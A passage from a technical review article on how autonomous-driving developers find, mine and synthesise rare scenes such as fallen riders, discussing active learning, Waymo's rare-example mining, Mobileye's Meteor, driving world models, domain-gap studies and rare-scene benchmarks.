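NVIDIA also compared the system with human experts. The system and the experts each chose 19,000 images from 2 million recorded at night, to improve the detection of people and bicycles. On test images drawn from both selections, the system's choices improved bicycle detection by 5.9 points and the experts' by 1.4. On test images that only the experts had chosen, the bicycle gains were 3.2 points for the system and 2.3 for the experts, and the gains for people were almost equal. Both test sets are biased towards whoever chose the images, so a random sample of night driving would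 have been fairer. Still, matching the experts on their own images is a good result for an automatic method.

Training time limits how often developers can repeat this process. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a single driving detector can take 282 GPU hours. At that rate, an ensemble of eight, the number NVIDIA used for the night images, would need over 2,200 GPU hours per round. The paper proposes judging selection methods without training a detector, by comparing the selected objects with those in the target data.

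Disagreement also can't reveal an error that the whole ensemble shares. If all six detectors are 99% sure that the rider is debris, the image gets a disagreement score close to zero and stays unlabelled.

### Rare objects and hard objects

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) searched directly for rare examples within a single class. A family hatchback and a flatbed trailer are both labelled "vehicle", so counting labels can't show that one is much rarer than the other.

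An object is called rare if the training data contain few like it, and hard if the recording doesn't show enough of it, for instance because a wall hides most of it. A rider lying in plain view 20 metres ahead is rare but not hard, whereas one lying 80 metres away behind a hedge is both.

Their main method has four steps:

1. Train a detector on the labelled recordings.
2. For every object it detects, extract the numbers that the network computed for that part of the scene, and compress them into a shorter list x.
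3. Train a second model, called a normalising flow, to estimate how densely the examples cluster around any x.
4. Score each object in the unlabelled recordings by −log p(x), so that objects in sparse regions score highest.

The flow is a reversible function that turns x into another list of numbers, z. Training shapes the function so that the z values form a simple bell-shaped cloud whose density is known everywhere. The density at x is then

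log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. Earlier researchers applied flows to raw images and found that unfamiliar images could receive high probabilities. The detector's internal features work better because they reflect more of what an object is like than of how neighbouring pixels match.

A simpler method starts from the disagreement among five detectors and discards hard objects, defined as those more than 50 metres away or with fewer than about 200 lidar points.

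To test these methods, Jiang and colleagues gave the detector full labels for 10% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset and hid the labels for the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks (a track is one object followed through a recording) to label, about 3% of those remaining. They labelled all the other tracks with software and retrained the detector on everything. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare objects.

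| How the method chose tracks | Large vehicles among those chosen | Average precision for large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.355 |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.7% | 0.353 |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% | 0.478 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 0.483 |

Selecting by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as random selection, but the detector did not get better at detecting them. The researchers also used the hidden labels to select the tracks on which the detector did worst, which scored only 0.341. They conclude that hard examples use up the labelling budget without improving the model much.

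The 30.97% improvement on rare objects reported in their abstract comes from combining low density with the filter for hard objects and a stronger automatic labeller. Average precision for large vehicles rose from 0.436 to 0.571, a gain of 13.5 points, or 30.97% of the starting value. The baseline used the same share of human labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. With 6% of the remaining tracks instead of 3%, the detector used only about 16% of the human labels and scored 0.612, slightly above the 0.602 of a detector trained with all of them.

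Large vehicles are only a rough stand-in for rare ones. They make up nearly 4% of the vehicles in the dataset, and a truck is thousands of times more common than a rider who occurs once in a million clips. Large vehicles also reflect more laser pulses, so a filter that requires 200 lidar points may favour them partly because of their size. A developer looking for people would need a much lower limit to avoid filtering out children.

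The highest-scoring tracks included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly. Labelling mistakes look unusual for the same reason rare objects do, so a person still has to check the high-scoring tracks.

### Searching by description

The methods so far choose recordings without being told what to look for. If the developer already knows that she wants fallen riders, she can describe one. A vision-language model turns both text and images into vectors, or embeddings, and its training places an image close to a description that fits it. The developer computes the embeddings of her recordings once. For each search, she embeds a phrase such as "motorcyclist lying in the road" and retrieves the images with the nearest vectors, usually by the angle between them:

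similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u is the vector for the text and v the vector for the image. The search takes seconds and doesn't need a fallen-rider class. However, a rider who occupies 1% of a frame may barely affect its vector. Computing a separate vector for each object solves this, but only if the detector has found the object in the first place.

A single vector also describes a sequence of events poorly. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to write small search programs that track objects over time. *RefAV* (2025) supplies 10,000 written queries for testing such systems on 1,000 recordings of about 15 seconds each. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry in this year's competition. Its language model writes a program from the query, and the program can use a vision-language model to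 check for things that tracks don't show, such as the road surface. The system then runs the program on real recordings, summarises the results, and uses the summary to correct mistakes.

The wording of a query matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues rewrite each query before generating code, but they forbid changes such as "passing" to "overtaking" or "stopped" to "parked". The repair step might also cause trouble with very rare scenes, because it treats a high share of recordings with no results as a possible sign that the program is too strict. A correct search for a fallen rider should find nothing in nearly every recording.

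AutoMine had the competition's best score for finding the right moments, a balanced accuracy of 77.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of irrelevant moments correctly rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Another team reached 80.8% when the task was only to say whether a recording contained the scene.

If both halves of the 77% average are equal, a search of the developer's 10 million clips would return about 8 riders among 2.3 million false alarms. A recall of 54% with almost no false alarms would give the same score and be far more useful to her. The published rankings don't distinguish between these cases. Their scores may also be too high, because the scoring method picks the best of ten confidence thresholds for each query after comparing the results with the correct answers, which a developer can't do with unlabelled recordings.

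### Mobileye's Meteor

A description helps find a scene only if someone knows which scene to describe. Meteor, a Mobileye tool that identifies what the driving software's failures have in common, writes the descriptions itself. It uses an index of millions of hours of driving, with embeddings for clips, single frames and objects. For every clip, a vision-language model also writes a description of about 120 words and scores properties such as visibility and rarity.

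Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the process as follows:

1. **A named hypothesis.** Meteor examines a failure on the training data and proposes a cause, such as the detector's apparent need to see a person's head, torso and legs.
2. **Queries.** It writes several searches that should find more such cases, including "Torso visible, no legs" and "Draped clothing person".
3. **Retrieval.** It runs the searches, ranks the results again and keeps the most informative ones.
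4. **A check that the failure recurs.** It runs the current model on them and accepts the hypothesis if the loss is significantly worse than average.
5. **Focused training.** It adds the examples to the training data. If there are too few, a generative model can produce more.

The check in step 4 could be stricter. People whose legs are hidden are harder to detect than the average object for any model, so a loss above average doesn't show that hidden legs are the cause. A better comparison would use people whose legs are visible, at the same distance and in the same light. Meteor may also test thousands of hypotheses, and some will pass by chance unless it confirms them on new examples.

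The theory behind Meteor comes from boosting, a method from the 1990s that trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe its aim as minimising the largest loss on any single example, which makes boosting very sensitive to wrong labels. If an annotator has marked a parked car as a fallen rider, a good model's correct answer will keep counting as an error. If the example's weight doubled every round, it would count about a million times as much after 20 rounds, and the later models would learn mainly from the wrong label.

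Mobileye's alternative, scenario boosting, takes the maximum over named scenarios and the average within each:

min_θ max_s E_{(x,y)∼G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) supplies varied examples of that scenario, each with sensor data x and label y. The model's output is f_θ(x), and ℓ is the loss. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then lowers that loss.

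Suppose the loss is 10 for an error and 0.01 otherwise. A scenario of 100 parked cars, two of them mislabelled, has an average loss of 0.21. A scenario of 100 fallen riders, of whom the model misses 80, has an average loss of 8, so training concentrates on the riders. Ordinary boosting would have given each mislabelled car as much weight as each missed rider.

Averaging only protects against scattered label errors, though. If the automatic labeller consistently labels riders on the ground as "debris", and the model has learned to do the same, the loss is low and Meteor does not detect a failure. The objective also does not account for how dangerous each error is. A developer would probably want to weight scenarios by severity, so that a missed person ranked above a misclassified airplane.

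Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that Meteor is not meant to cover "black swan" events, meaning combinations of conditions too unusual to recur. The method is plausible, and Waymo's finding that a small, well-chosen set of labels can help a lot supports the general idea. However, neither Mobileye's announcement nor the article by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gives any performance figures for Meteor, such as how many hypotheses turned out to be correct or how much the detector improved on scenes it hadn't trained on.

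A similar system, AIDE, uses vision-language models to find gaps in a dataset, then retrains a detector and checks whether the retraining worked. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out that AIDE isn't meant to run on live data in a moving car. It therefore can't search data the car has already discarded.

### Letting the dataset guide the cars

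Most triggers in the car are fixed, so a hard-braking trigger will save a late stop at a red light even if the dataset has thousands of them. *From Big Data to Fast Data* proposes that the car keep a running summary of what the dataset already contains and save a scene only if it brings the dataset closer to a chosen target. The paper describes the concept and its requirements but reports no experiments.

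An earlier version does have one. In their 2025 paper, Reis and colleagues gave each new image a probability of being saved:

P(save) = 1 − exp(−d² / 2)

where d is the image's distance from the average of the images so far, measured in standard deviations. (The formula applies after a short warm-up.) An image at the average is never saved, one at a distance of 1 has a 39% chance, and one at a distance of 3 has a 99% chance.

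Reis and colleagues tested their filter on a 20-minute drive, aiming to collect images with varied numbers of vehicles. It kept 817 of 1,356 images, a reduction of 39.8%, and a measure of imbalance fell by 25.9%. Images with more than 17 vehicles were still under-represented because the drive contained so few, and a filter can't add scenes that weren't recorded. The researchers didn't train a detector on the filtered images, so they measured the saving in storage but not any benefit to perception.

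The choice of target also affects which data are kept. In a test on artificial data, a second formula, designed to fill a bounded region evenly, did so better than the first. However, it discarded everything outside the region, where a rare scene such as a fallen rider might well be.

### Can a search find what it can't represent?

The main objection to all these methods is that each finds only what its trigger, query or embedding can represent. Many of them also depend on the same perception they are supposed to improve. Jiang and colleagues score only objects that the detector has found. The restricted trigger language relies on an existing object detector to tell whether a person is in view. *WOD-E2E* (2025), for which Waymo sorted its recordings into 11 categories of difficult driving, uses search rules based on automatic labels for objects and their movements. If the detector produces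 nothing where the rider is lying, these methods have no detection to score or search.

Some signals can be used to find rare scenes without the software recognising what is in them. A braking trigger, for example, can flag a scene with a fallen rider because the human driver recognises the rider and brakes. This works less well for driverless fleets, where nobody in the car reacts to what the software has missed.

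Meteor offers another way around the problem, because a single failure can prompt it to search for scenes that nobody asked for. However, a label must first expose that failure, and Meteor's vision-language model must be able to describe the cause. *WOD-E2E* guards against the problem by including a category of scenes that people picked by hand.

Developers can also estimate how many rare scenes their searches have missed. Suppose a braking trigger finds 60 fallen riders and a sensor-disagreement trigger finds 50, with 30 found by both. If the triggers are independent, the second has found half of the first one's riders, so it has probably found about half of all fallen riders in the data, which puts the total at about 100. Together the triggers have found 80, so about 20 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both triggers tend to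 catch the same riders, and it leaves out any rider that neither trigger could catch.

A random sample avoids that dependence. The developer could have the cars save clips at random moments and ask annotators to label everything in them. With 10,000 of these clips, she would have only a 1% chance of seeing a fallen rider, but she could measure how often the detector misses anything. If it missed nothing dangerous in the sample, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of clips with a dangerous miss below 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 in her 10 million.

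She should also keep as much of the raw recordings as she can afford to store, because a better embedding model next year may find riders that this year's search missed. Selecting recordings in the car prevents this because, as Reis and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, a discarded recording can't be recovered.

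## Can rare scenes be synthesised well enough for training and testing?

If the fleet has never recorded a fallen rider, the developer may have to synthesise the scene. For training, the scene only has to improve the detector's results on real scenes, which she can check afterwards. The requirement for testing is stricter, because the detector has to respond to the synthetic scene as it would to a real one. Otherwise, she may fix a failure that wouldn't occur on the road and miss a real problem.

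### Five ways to make a scene

The methods in the table differ mainly in how much of the scene they keep real.

| Method | What stays real | Who decides what to make | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging on a closed track | The car, its sensors, the road and the light | Test engineers | Measured positions of dummies and props, or annotators |
| Game-engine simulation | Nothing in the image, though the road map may be real | A scenario author, or software that varies the author's settings | The simulator, which placed every object |
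| Inserting objects into real images | The background and its traffic | Whoever picks the object and its position | The recording's labels, plus the position of the new object |
| Reconstructing a recorded drive | Layout and movements, as far as the sensors captured them | Chance, then the developer who picks and edits the recording | The recording's labels, or a detector's output |
| Generative world model | Any recording or layout that the developer supplies | Whoever writes the request | The requested layout; a scene made from text alone needs labelling |

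Staging a scene gives the most trustworthy sensor data, because a dummy in motorcycle leathers reflects real laser pulses and the car's own cameras record it in real light. But engineers can stage only a limited number of postures, jackets and lighting conditions in a day. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour, and safety, cost and legal constraints prevent developers from staging them at scale.

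In a game engine, the developer can place the rider at any angle and any time of day, and the labels are exact. The variety of scenes depends on how many 3D models and scripts are available. *Fail2Drive* (2026) criticises common benchmarks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, because they reuse a small set of models and typically test driving software on the same scenarios it trained on. Its own benchmark pairs routes that have the same location and traffic but differ in one respect, so any drop in performance comes from that difference. This measures how well software handles novelty in the simulator, which may differ from how well it does so on a road.

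### Inserting objects into real images

Zeng, Wu and colleagues built Dream4Drive, which adds objects to recorded video. It first estimates the depth, surface angles and edges of the recorded scene. The developer chooses a 3D model, such as a construction vehicle, and where to place it, and the software calculates how it would look from each of the car's cameras. A generative model then redraws the video with the object in it, including shadows and reflections that pasting would leave out.

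Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, also found a flaw in earlier evidence for synthetic data. Earlier studies often compared a detector trained on synthetic images and then real ones with a detector trained only on the real images for half as long. On the nuScenes dataset, a detector trained only on real images scored a mean average precision of 34.5 after the standard training length and 38.4 after twice that length. Detectors that also trained on images from two earlier generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive, scored 37.1 and 38.1. Both beat the standard-length score, but at equal training length Panacea's images lowered the score and SubjectDrive's brought no benefit.

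Three other generators scored even lower, between 35.4 and 36.2. These comparisons are weaker evidence of harm, because the three generators' results on a second, combined measure are so far below the others that they probably come from different detectors.

Dream4Drive did better with only 420 synthetic samples, compared with 28,130 real ones. The next table shows results for higher-resolution images.

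| Training length | Real images only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive's objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

At the standard training length, crude pasting achieved nearly as much as the more realistic images, so most of the gain came from simply having extra objects. With longer training, the benefit of pasting disappeared and the benefit of the more realistic images shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. A developer who tested only at the standard length would therefore overestimate what synthetic images add to a well-trained detector.

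The position of the inserted objects also mattered. Objects close to the car helped less than distant ones, probably because they hid other objects from the camera. Objects on the left helped more than those on the right, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the dataset having more vehicles on the left. The test images were ordinary nuScenes images, and most of the gains were for buses, trucks and construction vehicles. The study is good evidence that insertion can help with uncommon vehicles, but it doesn't show whether inserting riders would help a detector find real ones.

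### Dash2Sim and its work zones

Reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a scene through which the car can take a different path. Dash2Sim, published in June 2026, does this with ordinary dashcam videos. These cover far more places than a robotaxi fleet does, but each comes from a single camera whose exact position is usually unknown. Ghosh and colleagues reconstruct a drive in four steps:

1. **Locate the camera.** Software matches the video with Google Street View images taken at known positions, which gives the car's path and the true size of the scene.
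2. **Place the objects.** It detects and tracks vehicles, cones, barrels and signs, and estimates where each is in three dimensions.
3. **Add a map.** The road layout comes from OpenStreetMap.
4. **Replay the drive.** A simulator scores the driver's original path. None of the drivers caused an incident, so a low score probably means that the reconstruction or the map is wrong.

They applied this to 4,375 videos of work zones and recovered 4,244 scenes, about 35 hours of driving, which they call ROADWork4D. The 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100 in the replay became a benchmark for planning software.

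The planners had trained on ordinary driving, and the simulator gave them every object's position, so perception errors couldn't explain their failures. The best one, which combines a learned planner with rule-based safety checks, scored 57.5 out of 100. A purely rule-based planner scored 53.0, and three purely learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7. One of the learned planners collided in about half the scenes. Removing all moving traffic raised the best score only to 62.2, which suggests the layout was the main difficulty. The planners tended to follow the mapped lanes when the cones directed traffic elsewhere.

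The replay check may discard some of the most useful scenes, because it takes points off for hard braking and near misses even when the human driver did the right thing. When researchers replay a set of difficult drives from nuPlan, the fleet dataset the planners trained on, the human drivers score only 85, which would fail Dash2Sim's threshold. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that nobody yet knows whether a planner's score on their benchmark predicts its performance on the road.

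For perception, Dash2Sim so far provides material for simulation more than a test. The researchers rebuilt some scenes as images and compared them with real frames they had held back. Adding Dash2Sim's depth estimates reduced several measures of visual error by 10% to 19%, and one measure fell by 20% for cones. Such reconstructions could eventually let developers test whether a detector reads a temporary sign correctly. However, the videos all come from daytime driving in good weather, and a single forward camera can't show what was beside or behind the car.

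### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, meaning a learned model that generates how a scene would look and change. Waymo (2026), in *The Waymo World Model*, explains that it is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments after training on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that its own cars' sensors would record. (As Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, reported, Google brought out a successor to Genie 3 in October.)

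Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the Waymo car drives, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and what other road users do. They can also set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene by describing it in words.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Another simulation starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with generated images. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data for Waymo's sensors. Waymo considers this its most realistic and factual option, since it starts from real footage.

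Waymo also argues that generation works better than pure reconstruction when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. 3D Gaussian splatting, a common reconstruction method, represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. It can show what the cameras recorded from slightly different angles, but it has little data for areas they didn't capture. A generative model fills those areas with plausible content. This helps with testing, but the car may brake for an object that was never in the real scene.

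Waymo claims good realism and consistency, but its announcement contains no accuracy figures. It includes no comparison of generated lidar data with real lidar data from the same scene, or of a detector's results on the two. It also omits the share of simulations that come out wrong and any measure of how much the model has improved the cars' driving. The published clips are good evidence that the model can produce convincing pictures of very rare scenes, but weak evidence that the lidar data are right, especially for something like floodwater, which can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor.

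Google DeepMind (2025) says that Genie 3 is limited in how accurately it can model several independent agents interacting in one place. This could matter when simulating someone falling in traffic, where one driver brakes, another swerves and a third sees neither. Waymo's extra training on driving may have reduced this problem, but the company has published no test of whether it did.

### A truck full of trees

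M4World, a world model from the Chinese company Meituan and its academic partners, has been tested more directly on a rare object, a truck carrying large trees (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, *M4World*, 2026). From behind, the branches hide nearly all of the truck, and hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such a truck.

Training on ordinary driving data didn't make the world model draw such objects reliably, so the researchers fine-tuned it on an equal mix of tree-truck clips and ordinary driving examples. To keep the model from losing its existing abilities, they left its original parameters unchanged and trained only a small number of additional ones. The fine-tuning took a few hundred updates.

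They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks in varied conditions, added them to 50,000 real clips, and trained a detector on the combined set. Its recall on 99 labelled boxes around real tree trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%. Its mean average precision on the regular test set hardly changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

The result is impressive, but the test is small. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the 99 boxes came from different recordings from those used to adapt the world model, so the detector might have learned to recognise the particular trucks in the test. Because so few clips are known, the boxes probably show only a handful of trucks. If they showed four trucks for about 25 frames each, and results for the same truck had a correlation of 0.9, the 99 boxes would provide about as much information as four or five independent examples.

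The comparison also leaves out a simpler alternative, repeating the few real clips many times during the detector's training. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variety in the generated data and how much from showing the detector more tree trucks. It would also help to know how often the new detector mistakes a roadside hedge for a truck, since recall doesn't measure false alarms.

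Generated data can also have wrong labels, because a label records what the developer requested, whether or not the model drew it. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for this in M4World's output in general. It found an object of the requested category in 90.6% of the generated boxes, compared with 95.4% of boxes in real video. It judged that the object matched a reference picture in 62.7% of cases, compared with 87.0% for real video and 13.4% for a previous world model. Despite this improvement, some boxes would still train a detector to report a vehicle where there is none, and the errors may be more common for rare objects.

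### Measuring the domain gap

The domain gap is the difference between synthetic and real sensor data that makes results on one an unreliable guide to results on the other. The most informative way to measure it is to build a synthetic copy of a real scene and run the same detector on both.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, recreated recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a digital twin, a detailed virtual replica of the districts' real roads, buildings and terrain. For each recorded car, bus and truck, they placed the vehicle from their library that was closest in size and appearance in the twin. A generative model then made the simulator's images more realistic.

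The table shows the mean average precision of three detectors, trained on real images, on each version of the same test scenes.

| Detector | Real images | Simulator images | Translated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors lost about half of their precision on the simulator's images, and translation recovered between 15% and 27% of the loss. Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image realism that compares two collections of images using a neural network's internal features, improved much more, falling by 87%. Images can therefore become far more realistic by this measure while detectors still respond to them quite differently than to real ones.

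Some of the remaining loss comes from geometry, because the corners of the substitute vehicles were on average more than half a metre out of place and Lim and colleagues scored every version against the labels of the real scene. Scoring the synthetic images against the simulator's own labels as well would have shown how much of the loss was due to appearance.

The researchers also trained FCOS3D on synthetic images and tested it on real ones. It scored 6.9 after training on the simulator's images, 33.9 after training on the translated ones and 37.6 after training on real ones. Translation closed 88% of the gap between simulated and real training images, far more than in the first test. Training on both real and translated images raised the score to 38.6. Longer training doesn't explain this gain, because the researchers halved the number of passes through the larger dataset.

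However, the generative model had learned from real images of those training drives. A harder test used simulated drives that nobody had recorded, set in the same districts. DETR3D scored 29.4 when trained only on translated images of these drives, compared with 48.8 for real images from the two districts and 40.0 for real images from elsewhere. Adding the translated images of the recorded drives raised its score to 45.5, above the score for real images from elsewhere. PETR scored slightly lower with all the translated images (49.1) than with real images from elsewhere (50.6). DETR3D scored highest, at 51.0, when trained on all the translated images and the real images from elsewhere, although it also had more images to learn from.

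These results cover only cars, buses and trucks. The researchers edited one recorded drive so that a car overtakes and stops in front, but they present this as a first attempt and didn't use it to train or test a detector.

Synthetic lidar data has a domain gap too. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained detectors on digital twins of two road junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles, and tested them on real data from roadside lidar. Four differences between the twins and the real data accounted for most of the gap. The twins had no walking pedestrians, so detectors couldn't learn to find them from this data, however realistic the surfaces were. The twins' frames had about 220,000 points, while the real frames had been cropped to 50,000. The virtual objects were too small and had too few points, and the sensor in the Hannover twin was in the wrong place.

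The researchers corrected these differences using real validation data, then tested the corrections on other real data. Typically, a quarter to three-quarters of the improvement carried over. The figure was about 85% in the last round for Hannover, but there the validation and test data came from the same recording sessions. A developer who adjusts a simulator to match a few real recordings should therefore expect a smaller benefit on other data, and should keep some recordings aside to measure it.

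Synthetic test scenes need to reproduce a detector's individual failures as well as its average performance. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 riders in real recordings and 10 of 100 in synthetic copies of the same scenes. The synthetic scenes predict its real failures well if it misses the same 10 riders both times, but they predict none of them if the two sets of 10 don't overlap.

To make this comparison for fallen riders, the developer needs some real recordings of them. She has none, but she can record substitutes on a closed track. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a complete digital twin of Mcity, a test facility for automated vehicles. With a track and its twin, she could stage a dummy rider in a hundred combinations of posture, clothing and light, recreate each one virtually, and compare the detector's results on each real and virtual pair. If the results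 agreed, she could trust the simulator more for similar riders on similar roads, though the agreement would be much weaker evidence for a rider in floodwater.

### What can a generator know about missing data?

The most serious objection to world models is that they may be least accurate in the situations developers need them for. Recordings of ordinary driving show thousands of cars stopping in time and almost none hitting anyone. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias. The drivers of data-collection cars resolve most conflicts before they become dangerous, so the recordings leave out the worst outcomes, and models trained on them fail systematically in safety-critical situations. If such a model were used to simulate the car continuing towards the fallen rider, it might show the rider getting out of the way in time.

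*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator steered towards danger may produce scenes that score as dangerous on a crude measure but are physically impossible, or may keep producing the same few kinds of corner case. Training on such scenes could improve results on synthetic tests without making the car any safer.

One reply is that a model can learn about rare things from general video. A Waymo spokeswoman, quoted by TTNews, said that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the new model can go beyond what the fleet has observed. This is plausible for how things look, because there is plenty of footage of elephants and floods online, even if no robotaxi has encountered either. But internet videos don't come with matching lidar data, so the model has to infer it from objects for which it had both camera and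 lidar data in training. Waymo's clips support the claim about appearance, but the company hasn't published measurements that would show whether the generated lidar data is accurate.

General video also includes crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trains its model on real accident videos together with routine driving, so that it will show both good and bad outcomes. This addresses survivorship bias more directly than adding videos of elephants would. Accident videos are still a selected sample, because they include only crashes that someone filmed, and crashes with an unusual cause will be rare among them too. The paper also uses real sensor recordings of staged pedestrian crossings to check whether using the model to choose a car's actions works outside simulation.

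Physical constraints can also limit a generator's mistakes. Lim and colleagues gave their generator the depth, object classes and rendered appearance of each simulated scene, so the positions of buildings, for example, were already set. Dream4Drive takes similar information from the recorded video. Both methods improved detection on real images, which is reasonable evidence that such constraints help with ordinary vehicles. But the constraints don't determine how a rider slides after a fall or how the driver behind reacts.

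Adapting a world model on a few real clips has the most direct evidence of working for a rare object, because it made the tree-truck detector much better on real trucks. But the objection is partly right, since the world model was unreliable on such objects until it was adapted on real examples. The method therefore suits a developer who has recorded one or two fallen riders and wants more variety, but it can't help with an object that nobody has recorded.

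These replies don't address the other half of the objection, that a generator produces only the scenes someone thought to request. An engineer who has never heard of naval air stations won't ask for a stop sign that protects jet fighters. Software can search for settings that make the car fail, but only among settings that someone has defined. Researchers who edit recorded scenes, as Luo and colleagues did for ExceptionDrive, also have to decide what to put in them. Dashcam videos and accident footage partly avoid this problem because they record events that nobody had to imagine, although someone still has to select the videos.

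The developer can at least measure how good her requests are. She could freeze her list of requested scenes, wait a year, and count how many of the dangerous scenes her fleet recorded in that time were already on it. If 30 of 40 were, the list would have covered about three-quarters of her cars' dangerous encounters that year. The other ten would be scenes she had failed to imagine, and she could use the real clips of them to adapt the generator.

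## How well do current systems perform on datasets of rare scenes?

A developer whose fleet has never recorded a fallen rider can test her system on rare scenes that others have collected. Researchers have published datasets of such scenes for about ten years. The older ones test whether a perception model can detect unfamiliar objects, while most of the recent ones test whether driving software plans a safe path.

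### The older perception tests

Lost and Found (2016) tests whether a system can detect small hazards on the road, such as lost cargo. Fishyscapes (2021) tests whether a semantic segmentation model can mark pixels that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has an anomaly track with varied, conspicuous objects and an obstacle track with small hazards on the road. CODA (2022) requires a detector to draw boxes around unusual objects in real driving recordings.

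Recent methods can score high on the anomaly track and still wrongly flag many normal pixels. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.83 out of 100 for the area under the precision-recall curve, about the same as an earlier method, Maskomaly. When the newer method's threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels, it wrongly flags 2.89% of the normal ones. That is nearly 60,000 pixels in a two-megapixel image, whereas a rider lying across the lane 50 metres ahead might cover about a thousand.

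Scores for whole objects are lower than pixel scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 48.7 on the anomaly track and 70.1 on the obstacle track for its method. The two papers test different methods, which may explain part of the difference. Pixel scores also favour large objects, so a model that marks a nearby cow perfectly but misses a distant box scores only slightly lower than one that finds both.

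### Four recent datasets

Three datasets contain real recordings of driving. They are WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult driving; nuReasoning, from the robotaxi company Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles; and KITScenes LongTail, which researchers in Karlsruhe released in March 2026. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of KITScenes LongTail. ExceptionDrive, the planning test by Luo and colleagues, adds artificial hazards to real recordings.

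| Dataset | Size | How the scenes were chosen | Best published result found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WOD-E2E* | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Search rules and a language model, then human review | 8.135 on a scale from 4 to 10 |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Researchers looked for closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and fast overtaking | About 5.1 out of 10 |
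| *nuReasoning* | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | A vision-language model scored clips, then experts checked the high scorers | 73.09 out of 100 |
| ExceptionDrive | 3,181 pairs of scenes | A vision-language model chose scenes to edit and reviewed the edits | 78% of plans enter the hazard |

In all four tests, the software plans a path from a recording, but the recording doesn't change in response to that path. The tests therefore can't show whether the software would recover from a small mistake. They also score paths rather than detections, so, unlike in the ROADWork4D work-zone benchmark, a bad path may mean that the software missed the hazard or that it detected the hazard and still chose badly.

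### How rare are Waymo's rare scenes?

Waymo says the scenes in *WOD-E2E* occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. That figure comes from a search of 6.39 million miles of driving. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,070 miles.

The 0.03% is a share of miles and covers all eleven categories together, from roadworks to animals on the road. At 25 miles per hour, a 20-second scene covers about 0.14 miles, so 2,070 miles would contain about 15,000 scenes, or one for every 430 miles of total driving. A fallen rider who appears once per million miles would be over 2,000 times rarer. The dataset does include some much rarer events, such as a falling scooter, but its threshold doesn't guarantee that a typical scene is that rare.

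Waymo gives the dataset's total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds make 22.3 hours, the figure *nuReasoning* gives. The software predicts the car's path for the next five seconds from the images of eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a command to go left, right or straight on.

Comparing this path with the recorded one would penalise reasonable alternatives, so Waymo uses human ratings. Raters select three possible paths at the moment when the car has to make a decision. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if several faults coincide. The software's score against each rated path is

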